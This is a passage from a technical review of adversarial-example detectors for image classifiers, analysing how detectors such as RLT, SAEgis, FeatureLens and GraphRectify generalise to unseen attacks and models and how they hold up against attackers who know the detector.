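| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |

Another detector reportedly withstood L2 changes of up to 8.9 on handwritten digits. That is more than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn a 3 into a real 8.

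The most likely explanation for these figures is that most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks, while the theorem covers every possible perturbation. We can't infer anything about the best classifier from a detection rate for a few attacks, even if that rate is accurate.

Passing the check doesn't show that a detector is robust either. Yun and colleagues used RLT at a 5% false-positive rate and detected 88.86% of AutoAttack images at 8/255, and the classifier's clean error was 7.51%. The formula gives about 76%, just below the 79% that classifiers had reached at 4/255, so the detector passes. But when Yun and colleagues attacked the classifier and the detector together, the system's robust accuracy fell below 24%.

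The theory best fits systems with mathematically proven robustness. One certified detector reached 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. At 16/255 and 8/255 respectively, the figures were 32% and 33%. These results are a less demanding test of the theory than they look, because extra computation can clearly help with certification. In principle, a computer could certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby point.

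### What the equivalence leaves open

A system that can refuse to answer may withstand perturbations twice as large as one that must always answer. This is a real advantage for detection because accuracy often falls steeply as the perturbation budget doubles.

Tramèr left open whether an efficient conversion exists, but considered it unlikely with this kind of search. Without one, a fast and robust detector could exist even if no equally fast robust classifier did. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches as researchers usually measure them, by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover. The first proof needs distances to add up, but two small patches in opposite corners don't make one patch of twice the size. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a patch detector that is much better than any patch-resistant classifier.

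## Testing on attacks and models the detector was not built for

A detector's builder chooses which attacks to train it on, but attackers can use any method they like. The pictures may also change after deployment, and the owner may replace the protected model. Researchers often say that a detector "generalises" without separating four different tests:

- a new attack method, such as training on PGD images and testing on Carlini-Wagner images
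- a new dataset, such as fitting on everyday photographs and testing on medical images
- a new type of attacker, such as training on white-box attacks, which use the protected model's gradients, and testing on black-box attacks
- a new protected model, such as moving a detector built for a ResNet-18 to a MobileNetV2

Training on many attacks and testing on the same ones measures none of these. The test images are new, but the detector has trained on hundreds of examples of every attack, so it could learn a separate pattern for each and still miss a new one. NeuroTrace's accuracy of at least 99.75% on six attacks comes from such a test. Ben Hmida and colleagues themselves note that the test doesn't measure performance on unseen attacks.

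Testing a method on many networks can also mislead. Yun and colleagues got good results with RLT on several families of networks, including a vision transformer, but they refitted it for each one. Their results show that the method works on different models when refitted, but they don't show whether a detector fitted to one model would work on another.

### How much detectors lose on unseen attacks

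Yun and colleagues compared older detectors on attacks the detectors had been trained on and attacks they hadn't. One was the latent neighbourhood graph, a 2021 method that finds reference images whose activations resemble those of a new image, links them in a graph, and uses a graph neural network to decide whether the new image is clean or attacked. The table compares its ROC-AUC with that of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

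| Dataset | Attack | Neighbourhood graph, seen | Neighbourhood graph, unseen | LID, seen | LID, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.736 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.914 | 0.631 | 0.680 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 0.988 | 0.947 | 0.859 | 0.662 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.995 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.903 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 0.984 | 0.896 | 0.981 | 0.526 |

On ImageNet, LID's detection of PGD fell from excellent to barely above chance. The neighbourhood graph's performance dropped most on CIFAR-10, where its ROC-AUC against AutoAttack also fell from 0.840 to 0.585. FGSM was much easier to detect without training, perhaps because its perturbation budget was 0.05 (12.75/255), compared with 0.02 (5.1/255) for PGD.

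Carlini-Wagner appears only among the seen attacks, probably because the detectors in the unseen tests were trained on it. If so, the table shows how well detectors transfer from Carlini-Wagner to other attacks, and training on PGD might give quite different gaps.

A detector fitted only on clean images has no such gap, because no attacks were used to fit it. Its scores still vary by attack, so a good result on one attack does not guarantee a good result on another. On ImageNet, RLT had a ROC-AUC above 0.999 against PGD but only 0.912 against Carlini-Wagner. BEYOND's ROC-AUC varied less, from 0.955 to 0.976 across three attacks, and UnMask's also varied little.

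### Training on PGD alone

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their response-profile detector on PGD images and tested it on four other attacks without retraining. The table shows the average ROC-AUC over nine combinations of three datasets and three image encoders.

| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD only | Lowest of the nine, trained on PGD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.922 |
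| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.924 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.904 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.901 |

These losses are much smaller than the worst ones in Yun and colleagues' tests. Flow, the attack that bends the picture, is the least like PGD and has the largest gap. It was also the easiest attack to detect when the detector had trained on it. Flow evidently leaves clear traces, but a detector trained on PGD only partly learns to detect them.

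The AutoAttack result is less impressive than it looks. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the standard AutoAttack with a 20-step iterative fallback, which is probably much closer to PGD. With one encoder, the detector trained on PGD scored 0.922, while the one trained on this version of AutoAttack scored 0.910.

The simplest baseline is the model's confidence in its predicted class, which needs no training on attacks. It did better than the PGD-trained profile in 10 of the 36 tests, eight of them on Tiny-ImageNet. On STL-10 the profile did better in every test, often by more than 0.2. So the profile transfers, but whether it is worth training depends on the dataset.

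### New attacks and new datasets cause different failures

The SAEgis paper varies the attack and the dataset separately. To test new attacks, the researchers chose attack-related features using SSA-CWA, an attack from 2023, then tested the detector on the newer M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The table gives the share of M-Attack images that each detector caught.

| Detector | NIPS17 photographs | LLaVA photographs | Medical images |
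|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, projection layer | 4% | 35% | 88% |
| Dense, three layers | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| PIP | 71% | 93% | 90% |
| SAEgis, projection layer | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAEgis, first vision layer | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 99% | 99% | 90% |

The choice of layer mattered far more than the choice between sparse features and ordinary activations. In the first vision layer, which responds to edges and fine texture, the attacks activated many of the same features. The overlap between SSA-CWA and the two newer attacks shrank in deeper layers. Adding the projection layer still helped. On medical images, the first vision layer alone caught 83% of attacks, the projection layer alone caught 30%, and the two together caught 90%.

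M-Attack and FOA-Attack activated nearly the same features in the first layer, and their detection rates never differed by more than seven percentage points, so the two are closer to one test than to two independent ones.

The sparse features were more useful when the dataset changed. With features chosen on one dataset and tested on another, the three-layer version of SAEgis averaged 93.1% precision and 96.2% recall. The three-layer dense baseline had 99.9% recall but only 71.4% precision because it flagged many clean images. When it moved from medical images to LLaVA photographs, it flagged about 95 of 100 clean ones. PIP missed more attacks, with 96.8% precision and 70.4% recall.

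SAEgis also raised too many false alarms. Its worst case was the move from medical images to NIPS17 photographs, where its precision of 81.9% implies that it flagged 22 of 100 clean pictures, 11 times its 2% target.

When a new dataset shifts the scores, recalibrating the threshold can help, as long as clean and attacked pictures still score differently. But a new attack can make their scores overlap so much that no threshold separates them well, as happened when the single-layer version of SAEgis missed 65 of 100 M-Attack images.

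The transfer tests also weren't fully independent of the detector's design. The researchers chose the three layers and the number of features by comparing results on FOA-Attack, using features from NIPS17 and test images from the medical set. They later reported this transfer from NIPS17 to the medical set as a result, and they used FOA-Attack as one of the new attacks.

### From white-box to black-box attacks

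Ben Hmida and colleagues trained NeuroTrace on three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR) and tested it on three black-box attacks (Square, SPSA and SIA), then did the reverse. Training on the white-box attacks gave 98.33% accuracy on each black-box attack. Training on the black-box attacks gave 100% accuracy on FGSM and APGD-DLR and 96.67% on PGD.

These percentages are consistent with a test on 30 clean and 30 attacked images. An accuracy of 98.33% is 59 right out of 60, and 96.67% is 58. If the test sets were that small, the detector could catch all 30 attacked images and still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

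The two groups of attacks also have more in common than their names imply, because SPSA follows an estimated gradient and SIA follows one computed on a substitute network. Only Square works without gradients. NeuroTrace's very large perturbation budget probably also made transfer easier. The result is encouraging but needs repeating with more images and smaller perturbations.

### A detector based on prime numbers

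Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, tested a wider range of attacks than most researchers do. Their detector compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. One is the space of the protected model's activations, where images of the same class lie close together. The other uses the image's pixels after a step called prime quantization, which treats each value between 0 and 1 as follows:

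1. Multiply the value by 10ᵏ and drop the fraction.
2. Replace the result with the prime number just below or just above it, depending on a secret bit for that pixel.
3. Divide by 10ᵏ.

With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the final value is 0.37 or 0.41. If an attacker changes 0.38 to 0.385, the result stays the same.

An attack moves the image towards another class in activation space but changes its pixels only slightly, so the image's neighbours in activation space no longer correspond to its neighbours in pixel space as they usually do. Kaul and colleagues measure this with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one set of points with the distances within another. It does not compare coordinates, so three points that are all 2 apart in one space match three points that are all 2 apart in the other, even if the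 spaces have different dimensions.

The detector applies this distance to the positions of the neighbours and to their class labels, and also measures how much the mix of labels differs between the spaces. It does this once for the nearest neighbours and once for a fixed set of cluster centres. A support vector machine (SVM) then classifies the resulting six numbers.

The table gives the detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven of the 13 attacks. Feature squeezing, an earlier method, compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying the image.

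| Attack | Prime quantization | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.9% | 68.9% | 82.7% | 74.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.0% | 73.6% | 86.0% | 56.7% |
| PGD | 97.8% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 81.0% |
| Square | 97.6% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 44.4% |
| Patch | 98.0% | 86.4% | 67.8% | 57.3% |
| Universal perturbation | 97.8% | 66.4% | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7% | 49.8% | 51.7% | 48.6% |

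The detector's accuracy was above 95% on every attack except blur, which changes the activations and the pixels in similar ways. MetaAdvDet, a 2019 detector designed to adapt to new attacks, scored between 41% and 52%, no better than guessing.

These results cover many attacks, but they may include ones used in training, because the paper's main text doesn't specify which attacks supplied the SVM's training examples. The table also omits the strongest competitor, a detector that applies several perturbations to each image. In a separate comparison on six attacks, with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer as the protected models, that detector had F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.96, and prime quantization had scores between 0.93 and 0.98.

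It's also unclear how much the primes contribute. Kaul and colleagues use k = 4 in some examples. Neighbouring primes below 10,000 are at most 36 apart, so the rounding changes a pixel value by less than 0.0036, which is smaller than one step in an 8-bit image. The quantized picture is almost identical to the original. At that setting, the detector probably works mainly by comparing pixels with activations, and a version without the primes might do just as well.

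### Are activations needed at all?

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, ignored the protected model completely. (The lead author is not the Yang who developed ML-LOO.) They described each picture with 51 numbers:

- nine for how its detail is divided between coarse and fine patterns
- 39 for the strength and direction of changes in brightness, including a 36-bin histogram of directions
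- two for edges and texture
- one for how far the picture lies from a reference set of normal ones

A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then labels the picture as clean or attacked. Yang and colleagues tried an SVM, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

They compared FeatureLens with HSGL, which groups images by which neurons are active. When the training and test attacks were the same, HSGL was 98% to 99% accurate, close to FeatureLens. The table gives the average accuracy when the attacks differed. DAmageNet is a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures.

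| Training attack | FeatureLens, SVM | FeatureLens, XGBoost | HSGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.58% | 92.43% | 84.60% |
| PGD | 97.29% | 94.72% | 84.39% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 94.95% | 95.49% | 84.70% |
| DAmageNet | 97.91% | 98.08% | 85.72% |

The simple image statistics clearly transferred better than HSGL's activation patterns. Similarly, in the SAEgis results, the layer closest to the pixels transferred best. Different attacks may leave similar traces in fine texture even when they disturb deep layers in different ways.

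A comparison with one activation-based detector isn't enough to show that activations are unnecessary. Yang and colleagues write that they kept DAmageNet for testing only, but they also report detectors trained on it. Their averages also seem to include a mixed test set that contains the training attack. Their proof that a linear classifier can separate clean pictures from attacked ones constructs a new classifier for each pair of pictures, so it doesn't show that a single classifier works for all pairs.

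Another weakness of texture statistics is that compressing, resizing or sharpening a photograph also changes its fine detail, so a fair test would need many clean pictures edited in these ways. Because FeatureLens doesn't use the protected model, it can't distinguish an attack that changed the label from one that failed, and it provides no evidence about the correct label.

Yang and colleagues also tested FeatureLens on images designed to make vision-language models follow harmful requests. Its accuracy rose from 86.82% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 98.20% with no limit. The smallest budget tested was twice the usual 8/255, so accuracy could be much lower on subtler attacks.

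### Replacing the protected model

FeatureLens can still be used when the protected model changes, although attacks computed on the new model may look different. A detector that reads activations has a more immediate problem, because the new model's activations have different meanings and often different dimensions. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested whether such a detector can be adapted instead of retrained.

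Their detector works as follows:

1. Take the activations from four stages of the classifier, average each channel over the image, and convert each stage's averages into a list of 128 numbers, called a node.
2. Link the four nodes according to their similarity.
3. Update each node twice using the nodes linked to it.
4. Summarise the nodes, the links and the disagreement between linked nodes, and have a small network turn the summary into the probability of an attack.

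The weight of the link from node i to node j is

A_ij = ( max(0, cos(v_i, v_j)) + 1[i = j] ) / (the same quantity summed over all j),

where cos is the cosine similarity and 1[i = j] adds 1 to a node's link with itself. If there were only two nodes, with a similarity of 0.5, each would give itself a weight of 2/2.5 = 0.8 and the other a weight of 0.2. An attack that changes one stage more than the others changes these weights, so the links themselves carry information about the attack.

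When a new classifier replaces the old one, GraphRectify keeps everything from the second step on. It learns a new conversion for the first step and then corrects each node:

ṽ_i = v_i + 0.1 · tanh( R_i(v_i, u_i) ).

Here v_i is the node from the new classifier, u_i is the matching node from the old classifier for the same image, and R_i is a small network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can't change any of the 128 numbers by more than 0.1.

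Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-34, ResNet-34 with ResNet-18, and ResNet-18 with MobileNetV2. They used CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and adapted the detector using 1% to 100% of the training data. All the attacks were also designed to lower the detector's score, so the results aren't comparable with those of the other detectors in this section.

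The old detector, used without adaptation, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.299 across all the tests. A new detector trained from scratch averaged 0.840, and GraphRectify averaged 0.877.

Even a useless detector would score below 0.5 here, because the attacks lowered the scores of attacked images. The 0.299 therefore doesn't mean that the old detector had learned the opposite of what it needed. For MobileNetV2, where this approach scored only 0.141, the layer sizes didn't match, so the detector used random, untrained conversions at stages where the old ones didn't fit. Nobody would deploy a detector with untrained conversions, so the comparison with training from scratch is more useful.

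| Training data used | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, GraphRectify | STL-10, from scratch | STL-10, GraphRectify | SVHN, from scratch | SVHN, GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.771 | 0.903 |
| 5% | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.802 | 0.758 | 0.838 | 0.944 |
| 10% | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.830 | 0.947 |
| 25% | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.943 |
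| 100% | 0.888 | 0.932 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.821 | 0.954 |

With 1% of the data, training from scratch was better on average, at 0.789 compared with 0.764. This is a weakness for GraphRectify, since a shortage of data is one of the main reasons to reuse a detector. With at least 25% of the data, GraphRectify did better on all three datasets. Its overall advantage still depends on SVHN. Averaged over the other two datasets and all amounts of data, training from scratch was slightly better, at 0.850 compared with 0.846.

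The number of training steps may explain part of this pattern. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used batches of 128 images and went through the data five times on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 30 times on SVHN. With 1% of the training data, that gives roughly 20 steps on CIFAR-10 (about 420 images), roughly five on STL-10 (about 90 images) and at least 150 on SVHN. GraphRectify's poor results with 1% of the data on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 could therefore come from too little training as well as too few images.

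Each pass also used at most 20 batches, so on CIFAR-10, using more than about 6% of the data gave no additional updates. This may be why training from scratch didn't improve between 10% and 100% of the data, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap. SVHN is better evidence for GraphRectify because training from scratch stayed near 0.83 there even with hundreds of updates.

### What GraphRectify actually reuses

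Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested GraphRectify without the correction, and the average fell to 0.819. The average was the same when they kept the correction but replaced the old classifier's nodes with zeros. Both versions kept the old detector's learned graph and did worse than training from scratch.

So the graph doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The gain appears only when the detector also has the old classifier's information about each image, and information from a second classifier could help any detector. Comparing GraphRectify with a new detector, trained from scratch using both classifiers, would settle where the gain comes from. If the new detector did as well, the benefit would come from the second network and not from reusing what the old detector had learned.

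The attacks may also have been weaker against GraphRectify. During training, it blocks gradients from passing through the old classifier, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't say whether the attacks removed this block. If the block stayed in place, the attacker ignored part of the detector.

Keeping the old classifier also adds computation, because it has to run on every image. This matters most when moving from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, where GraphRectify had its biggest advantage (0.850 compared with 0.781). A phone that uses MobileNetV2 to save computation would also have to run ResNet-18. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest training a smaller network to imitate the old classifier's nodes. They tested only convolutional networks, so it isn't known whether a detector can move to a vision transformer this way.

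### Small images, related attacks and missing thresholds

Most of these tests used small images, and the GraphRectify tests shrank STL-10 images from 96 × 96 pixels to CIFAR-10 size. Results on small images don't reliably predict results on large ones. Against unseen PGD attacks, the neighbourhood graph's ROC-AUC fell by 0.28 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on ImageNet, while LID's fell by 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on ImageNet.

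Many of the attacks that were new to the detector also closely resemble the ones it was trained on. FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and APGD all follow the gradient of the classifier's error within an L∞ bound, so training on one helps a detector recognize the others. A harder test would leave a whole family of attacks out of training, such as every attack that bends the image or every attack confined to a patch.

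ROC-AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they all rise or fall together, even though a fixed threshold may then fail. This problem is especially likely with new attacks and datasets. A FeatureLens neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images had a ROC-AUC of 0.992 on DAmageNet but an accuracy of only 86.17%. GraphRectify's average ROC-AUC of 0.877 corresponds to 70.8% accuracy at its fixed threshold. SAEgis avoided this problem by setting the threshold before the test and reporting precision and recall, which revealed the rise in false alarms from 2% to 22%.

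## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An attack can be new to a detector without being designed to evade it. PGD, Square and Flow are designed only to change the classifier's label. If their images get a high detection score, that is partly because the attacks weren't designed to keep it low. In *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, for example, every attack targets only the vision-language model.

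An attacker who knows about the detector also tries to keep the score below the threshold. Many perturbations can change a picture's label, and an ordinary attack returns whichever one it reaches, so a ROC-AUC of 0.99 describes only the perturbations that such attacks tend to find. An informed attacker needs just one that gets a normal score. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-evaluated ten detectors and found that an attacker with full knowledge could evade all of them. Tramèr later proved that robust detection implies robust classification, which makes this result less surprising.

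### What a sound test has to show

Vashagh and Razavi-Far ask evaluators to attack each detector directly, check that the perturbations stay within the budget, and report how often the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner also ask for detection rates at a stated false-positive rate. With a check for misleading gradients added, a sound test has four requirements:

1. The attack changes the classifier's label, and the paper reports how often.
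2. The attack targets the whole detector as well as the classifier.
3. The results are for a fixed false-positive rate.
4. A second attack that needs no gradients confirms the result.

The reason for reporting how often the label changes is easiest to see in the formula for system robust accuracy. Let a be the share of correctly classified images whose label the attack changes, and e the share of those that also escape detection. Then

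system robust accuracy = 1 − a · e.

Protection is 70% both when an attack changes 30% of labels and always escapes detection, and when it changes every label and escapes 30% of the time. Reporting only e would make the same protection look hopeless in one case and quite good in the other.

A detector looks stronger when the attack targets only part of it. Yun and colleagues tested this with RLT, which combines recovery testing (RT) and logit-layer testing (LT), at a false-positive rate of 50%. System robust accuracy was 68.53% when the attack targeted the combined score, 72.06% when it targeted only RT, and 73.05% when it targeted only LT.

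Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. They point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never raises a false alarm, or useless if it flags many clean images. They also warn against testing only on handwritten digits, because the one of the ten detectors that worked best on digits was completely ineffective on CIFAR-10.

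The gradient-free check matters because most strong attacks follow gradients, and some detectors contain steps with no useful gradient, such as RLT's conversion of scores to percentiles. An attack can get stuck at such a step even when a perturbation that evades the detector exists. Yun and colleagues accounted for this in their main attacks and then ran SimBA, which uses only a model's outputs, with 1,000 queries per image. SimBA cut the undefended classifier's robust accuracy to 5.54%, while the system with RLT kept 97.62% at a 5% false-positive rate. But SimBA never queried the detector's score, so it was one more attack that did not target RLT. The result doesn't show whether a gradient-free attack on the whole system would do better than the gradient-based ones.

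A detector's settings should also be fixed before the attack. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that untargeted attacks reduced the detection rate of AmI, a defence based on facial features, to 0%, even when they were not designed to evade it. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replies that AmI still works against Carlini's attack with different settings, and criticises his evaluation for counting only missed attacks and not false alarms. That criticism is fair, since a complete evaluation needs both rates. The result with new settings is weaker evidence, because an attacker could adapt to those settings too.

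### How RLT and its competitors did

Yun and colleagues used two kinds of adaptive attack on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. The first, Orthogonal-PGD, had also been used to test earlier detectors. The table shows system robust accuracy under Orthogonal-PGD at two L∞ budgets. DLA is the alarm model that Sperl and colleagues trained on dense-layer activations.

| Detector | Budget 2.55/255, 5% false positives | Budget 2.55/255, 50% false positives | Budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Budget 8/255, 50% false positives |
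|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.40% | 99.58% | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 98.81% | 13.80% | 48.20% |
| DLA | 62.60% | 83.70% | 0.00% | 28.20% |

Three other detectors in the comparison also fell to 0% at the larger budget and a 5% false positive rate. BEYOND did better than RLT at the smaller budget with the stricter threshold, so neither is best in every setting.

The second attack targeted RLT's combined score directly. With a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, system robust accuracy was between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on how the attack balanced its two goals. Under ordinary PGD with the same settings, it was 99.27%.

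A detector that flags half of all images at random is a useful baseline. If an attack fools the classifier every time, this detector gives the system a robust accuracy of 50%. BEYOND's 48.20% and DLA's 28.20% are below that, so their scores had become worse than random flagging at that threshold. RLT stayed above the baseline, but a system that rejects half of its clean images has little practical value.

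RLT may have stayed above zero partly because the attacker's two goals conflict. Yun and colleagues took 1,000 images that ordinary PGD had already altered successfully and, for each one, compared the direction that strengthens the wrong label with the direction that lowers the RT score. The cosine similarity between the two had a median of −0.762 and was negative for 99.8% of the images, so progress towards one goal usually undid progress towards the other. LT showed no such conflict, with a median of 0.088. On clean images, the median for RT was only −0.031, so the conflict may be mostly a feature of where ordinary attacks end up rather than something every attack must face.

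It's also unclear how much RLT gains from combining its two scores. Under Orthogonal-PGD at 8/255 and 5% false positives, either score alone gave about 17%, half of what the two gave together. Under the second attack at 50% false positives, RT alone gave 75.56% when attacked directly, while the combination gave 68.53%.

### Why each figure is only an upper bound

System robust accuracy under one attack is the share of images on which that attack failed. Another attack may succeed on some of those images, so true robustness can be lower than the measured figure but, apart from sampling error, not higher.

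For example, RLT's robustness at 8/255 was at most 33.70% after Orthogonal-PGD. The second attack lowered that limit to 20.72%, although the detector hadn't changed. Suppose 34 of 100 images withstand the first attack and 21 withstand the second. A real attacker can try both on every image, and at most 21 images would withstand both, possibly none.

The 20.72% is also an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.04 percentage points. An attacker who can repeat an attempt needs only one success per image, so counting only the images that survived all five runs would be more realistic and could give a much lower figure. The lowest average also came from the most extreme of the three balances that Yun and colleagues tried, so the worst case may be outside the range they tested. They acknowledge that stronger attacks on the detector, different restart strategies and query-based attacks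 still need testing.

This also makes rankings less certain. A detector may rank higher because it is more robust, or because the chosen attack is poorly suited to it. At a 25% false-positive rate, RLT scored between 44.48% and 54.32% under the second attack, compared with a reported 19.45% for BEYOND. The gap is large enough to be decent evidence that RLT is harder to evade than BEYOND, but it is weak evidence of how hard RLT is to evade.

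### Adding a detector to an adversarially trained classifier

When Yun and colleagues replaced the ordinary ResNet-110 with an adversarially trained one, system robust accuracy under the second attack rose to between 93.32% and 93.57%, with the perturbation limit still at 8/255 and the false positive rate still at 5%. Most of this should not be credited to the detector.

With the new classifier, the detector's design made much less difference. At a 25% false-positive rate, RLT scored between 93.97% and 95.40% and BEYOND scored 93.20%, whereas the gap had been at least 25 percentage points with the ordinary classifier. The threshold hardly mattered either. For the balance that gave the lowest figures, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% increased system robust accuracy from 93.32% to 93.43%, compared with an increase from 20.72% to 38.23% with the ordinary classifier. The most likely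 explanation is that the attack often failed to change the label, particularly because it also had to keep the detection score low.

Yun and colleagues don't report how often the classifier alone resisted the attack in that test. They do report it for another test, which paired the detector with three adversarially trained classifiers of different strengths. System robust accuracy is the classifier's own accuracy under attack plus the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong but the detector flags. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

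| Classifier's own robust accuracy | Attacked images flagged | System robust accuracy | Classifier's mistakes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 77.44% | 76% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 74.57% | 71% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 83.08% | 62% |

With the strongest classifier, the classifier contributes 55.88 points of the combined figure and the detector contributes 27.20. The detector flagged 82% of the attacked images that the classifier labelled correctly, but only 62% of those the classifier mislabelled, where detection matters most.

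System robust accuracy can also be high when few attacked images get the right label. Of 100 attacked images, the system with the strongest classifier rejects about 73, accepts a wrong label for 17 and accepts the right label for 10. That may be acceptable if a person can review the rejected images, but probably not if the system has to keep working under attack.

The 83.08% and the 93% aren't directly comparable, because the first is calculated over all test images and the second only over those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. This may explain part of the difference, but the classifiers may also have differed.

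The combination still looks more promising than a detector alone, because the two components fail on partly different images and an attacker has to fool both with one perturbation. However, it requires retraining the protected model, and many people choose a detector to avoid that.

### A verifier trained against informed attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a verifier, a second network that checks the classifier's prediction, on PGD attacks aimed at both networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each test run used 1,000 attacked images, all of which had fooled the classifier. The table gives the share that got past the verifier at a false positive rate of about 5%, and the share it caught at 1%. The L2 attack is a version of Carlini-Wagner with a budget of 3.0.

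| Dataset | L∞ PGD, escaped | L∞ PGD, caught at 1% | L2 attack, escaped | L2 attack, caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.23% | 21.53% | 95.63% | 1.43% |
| SVHN | 56.90% | 24.80% | 94.53% | 1.60% |
| STL-10 | 51.30% | 28.97% | 37.60% | 47.23% |

The verifier missed more than half of the attacked images, even though it had trained on this type of attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked simpler detectors in the same way, and the verifier did much better than they did. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the training against informed attacks. Two other L∞ attacks that were not used in training gave almost the same results, but one of them finished with the same detector-aware PGD as the main test, so its result adds little evidence.

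Almost nothing stopped the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a failure to transfer between types of perturbation, but the L2 budget was also larger than the L∞ budget, which allows an L2 norm of at most about 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. If the tests kept STL-10 images at their original size, the same L2 budget was spread over nine times as many values as on CIFAR-10, which could explain why the verifier did so much better on STL-10.

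The escape rates can't be compared directly with RLT's system robust accuracy, because they leave out attacks that failed to fool the classifier. In the formula above, they give e but not a. An escape rate of 57% would mean a system robust accuracy of 43% if the attack changed every label, but about 71% if it changed half of them.

### The response profile under attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked their response-profile detector, which summarises how strongly a picture matches 70 text prompts. They generated new attacked images for each detector they compared, using an attack that took that detector into account. For a ViT-B/16 encoder, the table compares the resulting ROC-AUCs with those from the ordinary attacks. The last column is for a Mahalanobis detector that uses the same model's embeddings.

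| Dataset and attack | Profile, ordinary attack | Profile, adaptive attack | Mahalanobis, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.741 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.699 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.640 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.982 | 0.814 | 0.741 |
| STL-10, Flow | 0.995 | 0.841 | 0.686 |

The profile outperformed the Mahalanobis detector every time, as well as three other detectors based on distances between embeddings. But on CIFAR-10, Flow went from the easiest attack to detect to the hardest. A detector's performance against an ordinary attack is evidently a poor predictor of its performance once the attacker takes it into account.

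Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the profile keeps substantial ability to tell attacked images from clean ones. This is true of how it ranks images, but ROC-AUC doesn't measure how many attacks a working system would stop. Their verifier had almost the same ROC-AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 (0.791) as the profile's average on that dataset (0.793), but it caught only 39% of attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate. The profile's detection rate could be higher or lower. They also don't report how often the attacks changed the label or include a gradient-free check.

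GraphRectify, whose reported tests were all detector-aware, has a similar limitation, since most of its results are also ROC-AUCs.

### Is changing every part harder than changing one label?

UnMask depends on an argument about attackers that its experiments didn't test. Freitas and colleagues argue that subtle pixel changes may be enough to change a label, but that changing all the parts in a picture at once is much harder. To pass off a bicycle as a bird, an attacker would have to fool the classifier and also make the part extractor detect bird parts instead of the wheels, saddle and handlebar.

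The argument is somewhat convincing, because the second task adds conditions that the same small perturbation has to meet. Each added condition can only reduce the number of perturbations that work, so for some pictures there may be none.

But the attacker doesn't have to change every part. UnMask has to accept clean pictures in which many parts are hidden, so it can't require a close match. Suppose it flags an image when the similarity is 0.3 or lower, and the attacker wants a bicycle to be classified as a bird, which has nine listed parts. If the extractor still finds three bicycle parts but also reports four bird parts, the similarity is 4/12, or 0.33, and the image passes. For classes that share most of their parts, such as cats and dogs, the attacker may not need to change any.

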